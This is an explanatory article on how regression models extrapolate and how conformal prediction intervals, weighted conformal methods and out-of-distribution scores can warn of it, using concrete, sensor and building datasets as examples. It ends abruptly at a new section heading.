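# Combining uncertainty signals to detect extrapolation by machine learning models

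## What it means for a regression model to extrapolate

A regression model predicts a number, such as the strength of a building material or the output of a power plant, from a list of measured inputs. It learns the relation from examples that include both the inputs and the outcome, and can then return a number for any input in the right format, including inputs unlike every example. The model extrapolates when it makes a prediction for an input where the training data do not determine the answer. Extrapolation is especially important for surrogate models, which are fast learned models that engineers use in place of slow simulations or experiments, because people often build them to predict how untried designs will perform. Chemists and materials scientists use the term "applicability domain" for the region where they consider a model's predictions reliable.

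Three signals commonly serve as warnings of extrapolation. The first is the interval from conformal prediction, a method that turns errors on held-out data into error bars. The second is an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how unusual an input is. The third is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among models fitted to the same data. A validity indicator uses one or more such signals to produce a single score or flag for whether to rely on a prediction. The indicator needs a defined target, but people use "extrapolation" for at least three different conditions, and an input can meet one without meeting the others.

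Concrete illustrates the problem well because it hardens for months, and a builder may want to know its long-term strength sooner. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used a public dataset of 1,030 concrete specimens, each with eight recorded inputs, including curing age. They trained models on specimens up to 28 days old, then used them to predict the strength of the 281 older ones. Eleven of the twelve methods gave a prediction and a finite interval for every older specimen, as they had for the younger ones. The typical error on the older specimens was 3.6 times as large as on younger specimens held out of training.

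### The vocabulary

$X$ denotes the inputs and $Y$ the outcome. The engineers train and calibrate the model on the young specimens, which are the source data, and then apply it to the old specimens, which are the target data. The training support is the region of input space that the training distribution covers, which here ends at 28 days. A calibration set consists of labelled cases that the modeller keeps out of training and uses to set interval widths or alarm thresholds.

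Most guarantees about prediction intervals assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new cases would not change their joint distribution. A random split of the young specimens satisfies this assumption, but splitting by age at 28 days does not. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their prediction intervals, so 95% intervals should have coverage of about 0.95. A method can also abstain, meaning that it returns no prediction or an infinite interval.

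Source and target can differ in two ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same, so $P_S(X) \neq P_T(X)$ but $P_S(Y \mid X) = P_T(Y \mid X)$, with $S$ for source and $T$ for target. Under conditional shift, the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. The concrete case is an extreme covariate shift, because the source and target ages do not overlap. As an example of conditional shift, Lawal and colleagues used data from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, with training data from before 1 December 2004 and target data from the winter that followed. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing changed how the sensor responded to carbon monoxide, and the typical error doubled.

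Two numbers describe how well a warning works. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that an indicator wrongly flags. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Both numbers depend on which cases count as positive, so they require a definition of extrapolation.

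### Leaving the region of the data

The oldest idea is the geometric one that a model extrapolates at $x$ when $x$ lies outside the region that the data occupy. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take this region to be the training support and define extrapolation as any inference outside it about a conditional function, such as the average of $Y$ given $X = x$. They point out that the support is often unknown and hard to estimate when there are many inputs.

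So practitioners often substitute the convex hull of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\text{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \Big\{ \sum_{i} w_i x_i \; : \; w_i \ge 0, \; \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. Checking whether a new point lies inside the hull is a routine computation. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) treats it as a linear feasibility problem, in which the point is inside if some set of non-negative weights makes it a weighted average of the training points, and outside if no such weights exist. The hull has long been used to mark the region where a learned model is considered valid, and *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces its use with neural networks to Courrieu in 1994.

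Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that for data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training points, even when it comes from the same distribution. This happens because, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes, an object's mass concentrates near its boundary in high dimensions. For example, the outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of the area of a disc, but $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, of the volume of a ball in 100 dimensions. Nearly every new point therefore lies near the boundary, where few training points surround it.

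Balestriero and colleagues base the general claim on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. For points spread uniformly in a $d$-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point falls in the hull of $N$ others goes to zero as $d$ grows if $N$ stays below $2^{d/2}/d$. At $d = 100$ that threshold is about eleven trillion points. They also passed ImageNet photographs through a trained recognition network, kept a small random subset of the 512 numbers it computes for each picture, and counted how many test pictures lay in the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 numbers kept, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since such networks classify new photographs very well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model will perform.

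Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that whether a test point lies inside the training hull depends on the coordinates. If two training points lie on a line with some test points between them, all the test points are in the hull. If each point is instead described by the responses of two artificial neurons, each of which fires most strongly at its own preferred position, the line becomes a curve in the plane. The hull of the two training points is still a straight segment, and every test point is off it. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer of image classifiers to between 2 and 16 dimensions and found that 8, sometimes 4, were enough to keep their accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority of test images lay inside the training hull.

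Balestriero and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of all the others, and compressed them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the resulting pictures, the points appeared to be surrounded by their neighbours, so compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. The dispute over which space is the right one looks hard to settle, but the two sides are closer on the practical question. Bonnasse-Gahot also found no obvious relation between hull membership and accuracy, and a clearer one between accuracy and the distance to nearby training points. Distance also makes the result for images less alarming. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the training hull, but not very far outside.

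Two qualifications limit this argument against the geometric version. First, the theorem concerns the limit of many dimensions, and engineering datasets often have few inputs; the seven datasets of Lawal and colleagues have between 4 and 15. Second, and more importantly, the argument applies to the hull but not to the support. A fresh draw from the training distribution lies in the training support with probability one, whatever the dimension, even though in 100 dimensions it is almost certainly outside the hull. A point can also be inside the hull but outside the support, for example if it lies midway between two separate clusters of data.

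### What the data and the model class leave open

How uncertain a prediction is outside the support of the data depends on both the data and the class of functions the modeller is willing to consider. If the relation is known to be a straight line, two exact observations determine it everywhere, including outside the support. Without such knowledge, the data do not help there. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) write in their review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, that regions without data contain no information and that any statistical guarantee there needs additional assumptions.

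This suggests a definition relative to a model class. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, say that a model extrapolates at an input when its prediction there is underdetermined, meaning that many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data and the learning set-up. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, turned the idea into a number. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the training support, $\mathcal{F}$ the class of functions, and $d(x', \mathcal{X})$ the distance from a point $x'$ to the support. The extrapolation uncertainty of the class at distance $\delta$ is

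$$U(\delta) = \sup \big\{ \text{gap}(x') \; : \; d(x', \mathcal{X}) \le \delta \big\},$$

where the gap at a single point is

$$\text{gap}(x') = \sup \big\{ | f_1(x') - f_2(x') | \; : \; f_1 \text{ and } f_2 \text{ belong to } \mathcal{F} \text{ and agree on } \mathcal{X} \big\}.$$

This value is the largest difference, at any point $x'$ within distance $\delta$ of the support, between two functions in the class that agree everywhere on the support. No amount of training data could tell such functions apart, so the value measures only the disagreement that would remain with infinitely many training examples. It can never fall as $\delta$ increases, because a larger $\delta$ only adds points to search over.

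Three classes show how much the answer depends on the assumption.

For linear functions the value is zero at every distance, provided the training inputs vary in every direction. Two linear functions that agree on the support then have the same coefficients, so they agree everywhere. Suppose instead that every training mix contained half as much water as cement. One linear function could predict strength from cement alone and another from water alone, and the two would match on every training mix but differ on any mix with a different ratio.

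For $L$-Lipschitz functions, which change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the value is $2L\delta$, because both functions agree at the nearest point of the support and from there one can rise by at most $L\delta$ while the other falls by at most $L\delta$. This value is finite but may be too large to be useful. If strength can change by up to 1 megapascal (MPa) a day, then at 90 days, 62 days past the last training age, two admissible curves can differ by 124 MPa, which is several times the strength of ordinary concrete. $L$ has to be large because it must allow for the rapid hardening of the first days.

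For monotone functions with no other restriction the value is infinite. Take two curves that never fall and that agree up to day 28. After that one stays level and the other jumps by any amount you like. Knowing that concrete does not weaken gives a floor for the later strength and no ceiling. (In a gap between two stretches of data, the values at either end would squeeze a monotone function from both sides. The infinity comes from points past the last observation.)

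The formula describes a whole neighbourhood of the support, but a user usually cares about one input. *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) adapts it to that case by requiring the two functions to agree only at the observed inputs and measuring their gap only at the input of interest. For flexible classes, this version needs a limit on the functions' complexity. Without one, we could add any multiple of a function that is zero at every observed input, and the gap would be infinite.

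A regression model's predictions outside its training data depend on how the model is built. Lawal and colleagues trained several models on simulated buildings with glazing ratios up to 25%, then used them to predict the heating load at 40%. The simulated load at 40% averaged 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, because trees return a constant beyond their last split. An ensemble of neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model that drifts back to a default value away from its data, predicted 21.9. An engineer could not have determined from the training data which of these behaviours to prefer.

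### Where the missing information comes from

Data alone cannot determine a function outside the support, so extrapolation requires an assumption. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the usual assumptions into parametric forms that hold everywhere, properties such as monotonicity or smoothness that carry over from the support, and mechanisms such as physical laws. Their own proposal is of the second kind. They assume that, in each direction, the function's slope outside the support stays within the range of slopes found inside it. The same assumption can be made about higher derivatives. From this they compute lower and upper bounds on the function at any outside point. The bounds coincide inside the support and separate outside it wherever the data allow more than one value.

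The assumption that slopes outside the data stay within the range seen inside it fails for concrete strength as a function of age in days. Suppose strength rises as $a \ln t$ with age $t$ in days, which is roughly what engineers assume, and the data cover days 1 to 28. The slope falls from $a$ to $a/28$ per day over that period, and by day 90 it is $a/90$, lower than any slope in the data. The lower bound therefore implies a rise of at least $62a/28 \approx 2.2a$ between day 28 and day 90, while the true rise is $a \ln(90/28) \approx 1.2a$. If strength is plotted against the logarithm of age instead, the slope is constant, so the assumption holds exactly and both bounds give the right answer, but the analyst has to know to take the logarithm.

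*Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) in effect tests this point on the same concrete data. Claes and colleagues trained neural networks on at most 100 specimens, none older than 15 days, and tested them on 706 others. The predictions of ordinary networks lost the logarithmic shape as soon as age exceeded the training range. The researchers then added a penalty that pushed the average response to age towards a logarithm at evenly spaced ages across the whole range, including ages with no data. This brought the error close to that of networks trained on all ages. Applying the same penalty only at the training ages helped somewhat with 100 specimens and not at all with fewer, because the data had already fixed the curve at those ages and the penalty did not constrain it at older ones.

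Shen and Meinshausen found that noise can provide information about a regression function outside the range of the training data. The usual model adds noise to the outcome, $Y = g(X) + \eta$. If the noise instead perturbs the input, $Y = g(X + \eta)$, then some specimens recorded at 28 days behave like specimens of 30 or 33 days, so the scatter of outcomes near the edge of the data gives some information about $g$ beyond it. For strictly monotone, smooth $g$ and unbounded noise, they prove that the full distribution of outcomes on the support determines the distribution everywhere, whereas under the usual model the uncertainty about $g$ outside the support stays infinite. Using this result requires assuming that the noise perturbs the input.

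### Errors larger than held-out data led one to expect

Someone who relies on a prediction may care only whether its error will be of the usual size, and not about supports or function classes. Under the performance version of the definition, a model extrapolates where its error is larger than held-out source data led one to expect. Let $q$ be the 95th percentile of the absolute error on held-out source data. About 5% of ordinary predictions miss by more than $q$, so a single large miss is weak evidence of extrapolation. A group of target cases counts as extrapolation when clearly more than 5% of them have errors above $q$. Another measure is the ratio of the typical error on the target data to the typical error on held-out source data, and how far it exceeds 1.

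Both measures need the true outcomes, so they can't be applied at the moment of prediction, only used afterwards to judge indicators. They also show that geometry and error are only loosely connected. In five of the tests that Lawal and colleagues built, every target input lay beyond the source range of one variable. Despite this shared geometry, the error ratio was 1.4 for a power plant on days hotter than any in its training data, 3.6 for concrete, 5.6 for the glazed buildings, 14 for a ship's gas turbine at speeds above the training range, and 70 for the drag on a yacht hull above the tested speeds. The winter air sensor's readings stayed almost entirely within the earlier ranges, but its ratio was 2, worse than the power plant's.

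### How the definitions part

A toy case shows the difference between them. The training inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1, the outcome there is exactly $y = x$, and the fitted model is perfect on that interval. Only three things can vary: the input, the class of functions, and how the outcome depends on the input after training.

| Situation | Outside the support? | Largest gap within the class | Error |
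|---|---|---|---|
| Linear class; truth stays $y = x$; input 2 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Linear class; truth levels off at 1; input 2 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1-Lipschitz class; truth levels off at 1; fitted model also flat beyond 1; input 2 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Either class; the relation drifts to $y = x + 1$; input 0.5 | No | 0 | 1 |

When the model class and the true function are both linear, the prediction is exactly right and counts as extrapolation only under the geometric definition. If the true function levels off instead, the prediction of 2 is wrong by 1, even though all lines that fit the data still agree. A zero gap therefore means that every function in the class that fits the data gives the same prediction, which can still be wrong. In the Lipschitz case, the admissible values at input 2 range from 0 to 2, so the fitted model is correct only by luck.

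A related split appears when the training data have a gap. Madras and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on a noisy sine curve with inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The gap between 0 and 1 lies outside the support of the data but inside their convex hull. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of the data. They agreed much more closely in the gap, although nothing in the training set supported that agreement. The 20 networks are only a small sample of the functions that would have fitted the data.

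The drifting relation is the hardest of the four cases to detect. The input is ordinary, the functions agree, and the error is as large as with the misplaced line. Any indicator computed from the input, the model and the source data has the same value at 0.5 before and after the drift, so it cannot reveal the change.

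## Conformal prediction: calibrated error bars and what they assume

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, turns a model's errors on held-out calibration cases into error bars. It works with any regression model, because it needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes. The user chooses a miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the interval contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the data and even if the model is poor.

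### From past errors to an interval

The simplest and most common version is split conformal prediction. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, break it into five steps, which for regression are:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ cases.
2. Fit the model $f$ on the training set.
3. Compute the absolute error $|y - f(x)|$ for every calibration case.
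4. Sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Call it $\hat q$.
5. For a new input $x$, report the interval from $f(x) - \hat q$ to $f(x) + \hat q$.

Suppose the calibration set holds 19 concrete specimens, and the model's errors on them, in MPa, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.3, 4.7, 5.2, 5.8, 6.5, 7.3, 8.4, 9.6 and 13.0 (invented numbers). For a 90% interval, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, and the 18th smallest error is 9.6. If the model predicts 40 MPa for a new specimen, the interval runs from 30.4 to 49.6 MPa.

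With fewer than nine calibration cases, $k$ is larger than $n$ at the 90% level, so there is no $k$-th smallest error and the interval has to be infinite. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 cases.

### Where exchangeability enters

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new specimen's true strength were known, there would be 20 errors instead of 19. The interval contains the true strength when the new error is at most 9.6, the 18th smallest of the other 19. If there are no ties, this happens exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest of all 20. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the interval contains the true strength with probability 18/20, or 90%.

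The argument needs exchangeability only to treat all the ranks as equally likely. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general proof that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The calibration cases have to stay out of training because a model usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so the new error would tend to rank too high among the training errors.

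Only the calibration cases, not the training cases, have to resemble the new cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) put valid error bars on neural surrogates for physical simulations in settings that differed from the training data by calibrating on simulations that represented the new setting. An engineer who can complete some runs of the slow simulation in the new setting can do the same. For concrete, getting calibration cases would mean waiting until some specimens are old enough to test.

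### What the interval measures

The half-width $\hat q$ reflects the usual size of the model's errors across inputs like those in the calibration set, so 90% coverage overall can hide large differences between inputs. If nine in ten specimens are ordinary mixes with 95% coverage and the tenth is an unusual mix with 45% coverage, overall coverage is still 90%. Ideally, the guarantee would hold separately at every input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, without assumptions about the data distribution, any method with this stronger guarantee would have to return intervals of infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously.

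The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the modeller might have drawn, but in practice there is only one. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that this matters for surrogate models, whose calibration sets are often small. With 19 independent calibration cases, the true coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points across calibration sets, and about one set in twelve gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is about one point.

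The basic interval gives no warning of extrapolation. In the example, it is 19.2 MPa wide for every specimen, whether 7 or 90 days old. A score with the same value for every input has an AUROC of 0.5, and no threshold can separate the risky inputs from the safe ones. If errors on old specimens were 3.6 times as large as the 19 errors above, the ratio Lawal and colleagues measured on real concrete, only six of the 19 would be below the interval's half-width of 9.6 MPa. Coverage would be about a third, but the intervals would still be 19.2 MPa wide.

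### Intervals that vary in width

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, describe the fixed width as a major limitation and propose a method that lets it vary. The modeller replaces the single curve for the average outcome with two, one meant to lie above 5% of outcomes and the other above 95%. The fitting penalises outcomes above and below a curve unequally. For the upper curve, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which an outcome exceeds the curve and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short, so the best curve leaves about 5% of outcomes above it.

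These two curves form a band whose width follows the local scatter of the data, but the band has no guarantee. Romano and colleagues found that bands from neural networks can cover far fewer outcomes than intended. They therefore correct the band on a calibration set, using the score

$$E_i = \max\{\text{lower}(X_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - \text{upper}(X_i)\}.$$

If the band at some input runs from 30 to 50 MPa, an outcome of 53 scores 3 because it lies 3 above the upper edge, and an outcome of 48 scores −2 because it lies 2 below that edge, inside the band. The method takes the $k$-th smallest score, $\hat Q$, and moves both edges outward by that amount, or inward if $\hat Q$ is negative. The rank argument applies to these scores as it does to absolute errors. In a simulation with uneven noise, ordinary split conformal intervals were 2.91 long everywhere, while the adjusted bands averaged 1.99. Both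 covered about 91% of outcomes.

The width at an input $x$ is now

$$\text{upper}(x) - \text{lower}(x) + 2\hat Q.$$

Only the first two terms depend on $x$, and both come from the base model. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas, 2021) shows that this pattern is general. In split conformal methods, the modeller first chooses a family of intervals at each input that grow with a single number $t$, and the calibration set then fixes $t$. All variation between inputs therefore comes from the family, even if it uses the spread of an ensemble or the distance to the training data.

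Calibration therefore cannot correct how the interval's width behaves outside the data. If the base model consists of decision trees, which stay constant beyond their last split, a 90-day specimen gets the same interval as a 28-day specimen of the same mix. A neural network usually continues its trends, so its band may widen or narrow, or its upper and lower bounds may even cross, depending on their slopes at the edge of the data. Even a well-fitted band describes how much outcomes scatter around the curve, not how uncertain the curve itself is. Haußmann and colleagues state that conformal prediction does not control extrapolation outside the support of the calibration data.

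### Weighting the past errors

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift. Their version gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the target data. The weight of an input is the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

which is how common the input is in the target data relative to the source data.

The reason for this choice lies in the rank argument. Imagine all the cases on a table, with nothing to show which of them is the new one. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be it. Under covariate shift, a case with weight 5 is five times as likely to be the new one as a case with weight 1. So each calibration error receives a share of the total in proportion to its weight,

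$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new input $x$ receives the share $w(x)$ divided by the same total. Since the new error is unknown, the method places this last share at infinity. It then adds up the shares of the sorted calibration errors, starting with the smallest, until they reach $1-\alpha$. The error at which this happens is the half-width. If the true weights are known and the target inputs lie within the source support, coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$.

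With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the half-width depends on the weight of the new input as follows.

| Weight of the new input | Its share of the total | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest error |
| 11 | 10% | 99th smallest (the largest) error |
| Above 11 | Over 10% | Infinite |

When $w(x)$ is above 11, the 99 calibration errors together have less than 90% of the total weight, so no finite error is large enough. In general, the interval becomes infinite when $w(x)$ exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the sum of the calibration weights, which is a ninth of the sum for 90% intervals and a nineteenth for 95% intervals. Requesting higher coverage therefore produces more infinite intervals. A finite half-width can never be larger than the largest calibration error, so the half-width jumps from there to infinity without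 gradual warning.

Uneven weights have a further cost. If a few calibration cases have most of the weight, the interval depends on those few errors. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}.$$

If 99 cases each have weight 1, the effective sample size is 99. If nine of them instead have weight 10 and the other ninety have weight 0.1, the weights still add up to 99, but the effective sample size is about 11. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) notes that the new point's share of the total weight tends to rise when the effective sample size is small, which makes infinite intervals more likely.

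Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, worked out how this affects coverage. Let $K^2$ be the average squared weight over the source distribution. For large $n$, the effective sample size is about $n/K^2$, and coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of at most about $K/\sqrt{n}$. This rate holds if and only if $K^2$ is finite, regardless of how large the largest possible weight is.

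A shift that looks moderate can make $K^2$ very large. *Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) considers 500 calibration inputs from a standard normal distribution and target inputs from the same distribution shifted to a mean of 3. The weight is then $e^{3x-4.5}$, which is 0.01 at $x=0$ and 90 at $x=3$, and $K^2$ is $e^9$, or about 8,100. The approximation $n/K^2$ gives less than one calibration case, so in practice the interval depends on the one or two calibration inputs with the largest $x$. If the weights add up to 500, their expected total, a 90% interval is infinite for every $x$ above 2.84, which includes more than half of the target inputs. All of these inputs are still inside the source support, because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere.

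### The infinite interval as an alarm

An infinite interval can serve as an alarm for extrapolation. For an input outside the source support, $p_S(x)$ is zero and the weight is infinite, so the method correctly abstains. Lawal and colleagues found that weighted conformalised quantile regression abstained on 98% of target cases in the five tests where every target input lay beyond the source range.

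The normal example shows that a shortage of relevant calibration cases triggers the alarm, and this shortage can occur inside the support too. Lawal and colleagues checked whether errors in the estimated weights might be the cause instead. They ran a milder version of their tests, in which source and target overlapped and the true weights were known from the design. The method abstained as often with the true weights as with the estimated ones.

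The true weights are usually unknown, so the modeller has to estimate them, which requires target inputs but not their outcomes. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input the probability $\hat p$ of belonging to the target, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, up to a constant that cancels. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 90% intervals and an artificial shift in two of the five input variables. The shift reduced the coverage of the unweighted intervals to 82%. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with the estimated weights.

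The classifier has to classify inputs at the edge of the source data or beyond it, so the alarm depends on how well the classifier extrapolates. The alarm is also limited by its need for a collection of target inputs. If one strange specimen arrives among a thousand ordinary ones, a smooth classifier is unlikely to give it a large weight. The alarm is better suited to detecting a shift in a whole batch, such as the old specimens.

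Attempts to stabilise the weights can suppress the infinite intervals that warn of extrapolation. Tibshirani and colleagues found that one of their classifiers, a random forest, sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight. They limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. That is reasonable when the aim is a usable interval. But if 1,000 calibration weights average 1, a 90% interval becomes infinite only when the new case's weight exceeds 111, which the cap makes impossible. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that infinite intervals can still occur with bounded weights if the calibration cases have too little total weight. It also shows that clipping an unbounded ratio gives up the exact guarantee for the full target population.

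Even with perfect weights, the alarm depends only on the inputs. Under conditional shift, as with the winter air sensor, the intervals stay finite, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct for the changed response. Conversely, a straight-line model that is exactly right outside the support still gets infinite intervals there.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

For cases where exchangeability fails in some unknown way, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound on the loss of coverage. The bound uses the total variation distance $d_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $Z$ be the full sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with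 the new case and the $i$-th calibration case swapped. $R(Z)$ is the list of absolute errors for the sequence. Then

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{TV}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

The weights $w_i$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, unlike the density ratios of Tibshirani and colleagues. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary split conformal prediction.

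If swapping two cases barely changes the distribution of the errors, coverage can fall only slightly. For independent cases, the distance between the distributions before and after a swap is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases. With 99 calibration cases, each at a distance of 0.02 from the new case, a 90% interval loses at most four percentage points of coverage. However, the distance between the old and the young concrete specimens is 1, so a bound based on the cases themselves allows coverage to fall to zero.

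The bound on the errors can be much better than that, because it depends on whether the model's errors change, not on whether the inputs do. If the errors on new cases are independent and follow the same distribution as the calibration errors, conformal prediction loses no coverage, even when every input is outside the support. The power plant result in Lawal and colleagues' tests is consistent with this, since inputs beyond the source range increased the typical error by only 40%.

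The weights are useful when data drift slowly. Suppose the total variation distance from the new case grows by at most $\varepsilon$ with each step back in time, and the user gives the most recent case weight $\rho$, the one before it $\rho^2$, and so on. The loss of coverage is then at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, which is two percentage points for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.99$. Smaller weights on old cases reduce the possible loss but leave fewer errors to calibrate on, and if all the weights are zero, the loss is zero but every interval is infinite.

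The bound is hard to compute for a real shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating total variation without the two densities impractical. The version of the bound for errors needs outcomes from the target data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives generally tighter bounds using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller than total variation. The user must still judge how far the target has moved. The bound is more useful for explaining why mild shifts do little harm than for certifying an interval under a large shift.

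### Is a guarantee without shift worth having?

The conformal guarantee holds when new cases resemble old ones, but a warning of extrapolation matters when they do not. Barber and colleagues write that if a test point comes from a distribution with no resemblance to the training data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. They leave open whether one can tell from the available data if coverage is likely to hold.

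Conformal intervals at least have a known baseline. Suppose a neural network's own 90% intervals contain only 75% of a sensor's winter readings. The sensor may have changed, or the intervals may always have been too narrow and contained only 75% in summer too. With split conformal intervals and a large calibration set, the second explanation is very unlikely, because coverage on exchangeable cases is close to 90% by construction, so a fall to 75% indicates that something has changed. Checking for such a fall is nearly the same test as the performance version of extrapolation, with $\hat q$ as the threshold.

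This reply succeeds, but it makes conformal prediction a later check on a model and not a warning.

The check needs enough outcomes, and these can take months to arrive, as they do with old concrete. Among 100 labelled target cases, 25 misses would be five standard deviations above the expected 10. With only 20 cases, however, four or more misses instead of the expected two would occur by chance about one time in eight.

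## Out-of-distribution detection: how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution score compares a new input only with the training inputs. Unlike a coverage check, it does not require outcomes, so a user can compute it for a single case before relying on the prediction.

### Four common scores

The simplest score is a range check on each feature, meaning each measured input. It flags $x$ if, for any feature $j$,

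$$x_j < \min_i x_{ij} \quad \text{or} \quad x_j > \max_i x_{ij},$$

where $i$ runs over the training cases. With training specimens up to 28 days old, every older specimen sets off this alarm. An ordinary new case falls outside the range of $n$ training values on a given continuous feature with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 2,000 training cases and eight features, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 0.8%. With 100 cases and 800 unrelated features, almost every ordinary case lies outside the range on some feature.

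A range check looks at one feature at a time, so it misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of them:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With one feature, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the length and weight of some beams have a correlation of 0.9. A beam two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1, but a beam two above in length and two below in weight has a distance of 8.9, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

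A third score is the mean distance to the $k$ nearest training points,

$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(j)} \rVert,$$

where $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest training input. It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it does depend on the units. Recording age in hours instead of days would make age differences count 24 times as much, so analysts usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first.

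Kernel density estimation places a small bump, often a normal curve, on every training input and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

$K$ is the shape of the bump, $h$ its width (the bandwidth) and $d$ the number of features. The score is $-\log \hat p(x)$, which is large where training inputs are scarce. Some materials scientists define an applicability domain by setting a threshold on such a density.

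The last three scores need a threshold to raise an alarm. The rank rule from split conformal prediction can set one using the calibration inputs' scores instead of the model's errors on them, so no outcomes are needed. If new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee applies only to ordinary inputs, so even a score that cannot detect unusual ones satisfies it.

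### An input in the gap between two clusters

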